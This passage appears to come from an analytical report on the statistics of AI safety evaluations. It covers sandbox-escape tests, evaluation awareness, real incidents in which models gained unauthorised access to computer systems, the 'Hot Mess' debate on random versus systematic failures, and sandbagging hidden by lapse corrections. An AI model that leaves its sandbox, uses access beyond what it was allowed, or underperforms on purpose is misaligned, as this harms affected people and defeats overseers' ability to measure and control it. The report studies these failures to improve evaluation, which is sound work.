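Misses can be far more common than 2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for agents that carry out transactions in conversation with customers. The grader caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault. If it also caught a fifth of individual faults and raised no false alarms, a reported fault rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 5%. The paper presents such multipliers only as illustrations, because the share of individual faults caught may differ from the share of kinds caught.

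A reported rate of zero is even harder to interpret. If a grader never flags anything, f is 0 and m is 1, so the correction divides zero by zero. The paper concludes that such a result cannot put an upper bound on the true rate without independent human data. If the grader were known to catch 20% of individual faults, no flags in 1,000 replies would mean a true rate of at most about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

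*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies two further problems. When 1 − f − m is small, the correction becomes unstable and its confidence interval can widen sharply. Evaluators can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the grader has the same error rates on all of them. If two models both give harmful replies 0.1% of the time, but one writes in a style that raises f from 2% to 2.5%, their measured rates would be 2.1% and 2.6%.

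Lapses can break the same assumption. A calibration set drawn from a reliable model contains hardly any off-task replies, so it cannot show how the grader scores them. If the grader flags half of all off-task replies as harmful, a model that lapses on 2% of its attempts will have a reported harm rate about one percentage point higher.

### A gap of 0.2 percentage points

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

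The figures probably come from Siren, a test O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren gives a model a routine task in an insecure sandbox and places something useful outside it. The test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Some task descriptions stress urgency or tell the model to search for things, but none asks or permits it to leave the sandbox.

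If each model attempted 1,700 scenarios once, the two rates correspond to about 53 and 56 cases. The standard error of the difference would then be 0.6 percentage points, three times the difference. The results would be consistent with Mythos 5.2 having a rate anywhere from 1.4 points lower to 1.0 point higher than Opus 5.5. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.2 points would take about 120,000 scenarios per model. The fall from 39% to about 3%, however, is much too large to be chance.

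This calculation treats the scenarios as independent. If a model's behaviour depends heavily on the type of sandbox, 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes provide less information than 1,700 unrelated ones. If both models misbehave in the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario would make the estimate more precise.

Lapses could also produce the gap between the two models. A run in which the model drifts off task or the software crashes would normally count as safe. If both models had a true rate of 3.3%, but Mythos 5.2 lapsed in 6% of runs and the other model never lapsed, Mythos 5.2's reported rate would be 3.1%. A difference of 0.2 points in the rate of false alarms would produce the same gap.

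The models may also differ in how often they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses a separate set of automated audits, for which Anthropic examined the models' internal states. Awareness of being tested seemed to influence a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

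If each model was aware of being tested as often in the sandbox tests as elsewhere (43% of the time for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5), and never used anything from outside when it was aware, the rate in the remaining scenarios would be 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 (3.1% / 0.57) and 5.2% for Opus 5.5 (3.3% / 0.64). This would reverse the order of the models. The assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that we cannot tell from the published gap which model would behave better when it does not suspect a test.

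The definition of misbehaviour changes the figures far more than the choice between these two models. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, 杨 reports that 21% to 32% of scenarios involved reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox. Only 0.6% to 1.6% involved using an outside resource without reasonable grounds to think it was allowed, which Anthropic counts as misaligned.

### "It was rare, so it was a random slip"

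When a model misbehaves in one test out of hundreds, it is tempting to treat the case as a lapse. The argument has four premises:

1. The model misbehaved in only a tiny share of tests.
2. A model with a real tendency to misbehave would do so more often.
3. The few cases were therefore random slips, unrelated to the situation.
4. Random slips will be just as rare in normal use, where they will do little harm.

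If all four were true, a developer could set the cases aside. Each of them is open to objection.

The measured rate of a behaviour depends on what the evaluator divides by. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the first three, and a second report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth and gives the number of transcripts searched. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar problems when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count.

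| Transcripts counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 481 million of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| About 141,000 cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 43 runs of AISI's evaluation | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since AISI's nine cases were separate and involved a range of unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. But most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the first rate is very weak evidence of what a model does when it has the opportunity.

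The table also shows why a real tendency may appear only rarely. All four incidents in the large search occurred in evaluations built by the same company. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A lapse would be equally likely in any transcript, whereas these incidents all came from one unusual situation. The clustering does not prove that Claude would always do the same in that situation, because many of the other transcripts lacked the internet access that made the incidents possible.

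Suppose a model misbehaves in two of 1,000 different test scenarios. It may have a 0.2% chance of misbehaving in any scenario, or it may always misbehave in those two and never in the others. If 5% of real uses match those two scenarios, random lapses would still occur in 0.2% of uses, but systematic misbehaviour would occur in 5%.

Rarity alone does not show that a case was random. Rerunning the same scenario and reading what the model did are both better evidence. In its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and these actions served to complete the user's task. A lapse is by definition unrelated to the task, so these actions were not lapses, although random sampling may have partly determined whether they occurred.

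Changing the instructions is another way to check whether a behaviour is a random lapse. According to 杨, models in Siren reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. Clearer instructions would not reduce random lapses, so the behaviour depended largely on what the models understood about the situation, even though it occurred in only a minority of scenarios.

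Rare behaviour can still do great harm in normal use. At a rate of 0.01%, a service that handles ten million requests a day would see 1,000 cases daily. A model that passes 1,000 tests without a case could still have a true rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. These figures assume that real use resembles the tests. Anthropic warns that Siren's rates are not probabilities of real-world misbehaviour, since the scenarios are designed to tempt the model. Such tests may overstate the real rate, but tests can also understate it if users, or attackers looking for weaknesses, create a dangerous situation more often than the evaluator did.

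Random slips and systematic behaviour also need different safeguards. If copies of a model slip independently, a second copy that checks the first will rarely slip at the same time. But if a particular situation causes the behaviour, many copies may respond to it in the same way, and the checker may approve the behaviour. Treating systematic behaviour as random would therefore make this check look much stronger than it is.

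A misbehaviour rate of only 3% in tempting scenarios is evidence against the hypothesis that a model takes every opportunity to misbehave, unless the model recognised the scenarios as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly assesses pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies across most situations, separately from context-dependent misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

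### Random failures and systematic ones

*The Hot Mess of AI* gives a more careful defence of the claim that AI failures tend to be random. Hägele and colleagues contrast two kinds of dangerous failure. A model may consistently pursue the wrong goal, which they would measure as bias, or act in ways that serve no goal, which they would measure as variance. Their summary of the research gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. That would be an off-task response of the kind this report calls a lapse.

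Their central evidence is that error-incoherence, the random share of the error, rises as models reason for longer. The same rise appeared on multiple-choice safety questions, and on programming tasks as agents took more actions. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and gave a different response in nearly every sample. They conclude that failures on complex tasks will probably be inconsistent, and that future accidents may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a hidden goal.

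Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster. This suggests that the models learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. The task is artificial and has a single, well-specified goal. The researchers expect bias to dominate when developers train a model towards the wrong objective, because more capable models would pursue that objective more accurately.

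In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the random share of a model's error, or error-incoherence, reveals little about danger. It can be high in a model that makes very little error, and it is zero in a broken model that always gives the same answer. He also argues that consistent errors can come from a lack of ability rather than a tendency to pursue harmful goals. In a reply, one of the researchers accepts some of the criticism and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. The summary now states that they study what errors look like, not how often they occur.

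The objection matters for safety because two models with the same systematic risk can have very different error-incoherence. For example, two models might always take the same harmful action in the same 0.1% of situations. In all other situations, the first fails at random 5% of the time and the second 0.01%. If every random failure counts as variance, the first has an error-incoherence of 98% and the second 9%. A serving fault that garbled 5% of replies could raise the second model's error-incoherence to about the same level as the first's, making its failures seem almost entirely accidental.

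RobertM also disputes the claims about model size. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions and slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest group. The paper describes the effect of size as depending on the experiment, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Longer reasoning has a much more consistent effect.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that errors vary more when reasoning is longer but questions the explanation. It notes that, even among attempts at the same question, a long chain of plausible reasoning can support more of the answer options than a short one. The pattern could therefore come from the questions rather than the models.

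The paper by Hägele and colleagues is good evidence that repeated attempts at long tasks fail in different ways, but much weaker evidence that rare harmful actions are accidents. Separating bias from variance requires a known right answer, so for open-ended safety questions the researchers could measure only how much the responses varied. Ordinary test questions may also never create the situation that triggers a systematic failure.

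One study found that averaging several attempts reduces variance without affecting bias. On science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. But averaging is often impractical for an agent, because many actions cannot be undone.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also fail a capability test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. This would make a dangerous model look less capable than it is, and a lapse correction could hide it. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging.

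Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately fails 30% of the ones it can do, so it scores 42%. An evaluator finds that it fails 2% of easy, harmless items, treats this as the lapse probability and corrects the score to 43%. The corrected score is still 17 percentage points too low, but the evaluator may now believe that it reflects the model's full ability. If the model had also failed some easy items on purpose, calling those failures lapses would discard evidence that it was failing deliberately.

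Lapses should be equally common on dangerous and harmless items of the same length and format. If a model fails many more dangerous items than harmless ones that need the same skills, lapses cannot explain the difference. Refusals, gaps in training or deliberate underperformance might explain it, and the evaluator has to examine each. A model that deliberately underperformed by a small amount on every kind of task would be harder to detect. Its failures could look just like a constant lapse rate, so a good fit to the lapse model does not rule out deliberate underperformance.

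### Repeated attempts and failed runs

Some evaluators repeat one test many times, and others run many different tests. AISI's 43 runs made it possible to report how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, and Anthropic then examined the nine problem transcripts individually instead of combining them into one rate. Siren covers a wide range of scenarios, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani say Anthropic now runs it on new Claude models before release.

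How evaluators should combine attempts depends on the risk. A single success may be enough to show a dangerous capability, because an attacker can retry and keep the best result, and a single bad run may be enough to show harmful behaviour, because users cannot discard it afterwards. At the rate AISI observed, nine in 43, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in five independent runs would be 69%, but the majority result across those runs would usually be no unsanctioned action.

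Evaluators should also read the record of a failed run before replacing it, and publish the number of failed runs. METR restarts a run when its own infrastructure breaks, which is sensible in a capability test. In a test of behaviour, however, the model may have caused the crash, for example by damaging the sandbox, and restarting would remove that case from the results. In Yang and Wang's engineering tests, apparent software errors occurred almost entirely on impossible designs. If the reported rate of unsafe behaviour was 3.1%, but 2% of the 1,700 sandbox runs had crashed and been counted as safe, the true rate could be as high as 5.1%.

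An evaluator can also combine wide coverage with repetition. A set of 1,700 scenarios run once each is more likely to include a rare trigger than 100 scenarios run 17 times each, but a single run per scenario cannot separate random slips from systematic behaviour. The evaluator could therefore run every scenario once and then repeat only those in which the model misbehaved. At a misbehaviour rate of 3.1%, that would be about 53 scenarios, and ten repeats of each would take 530 runs. If the original misbehaviour was due to random slips, the model should misbehave in only about 16 of those runs. A much higher number would show that the behaviour depends on the scenario.
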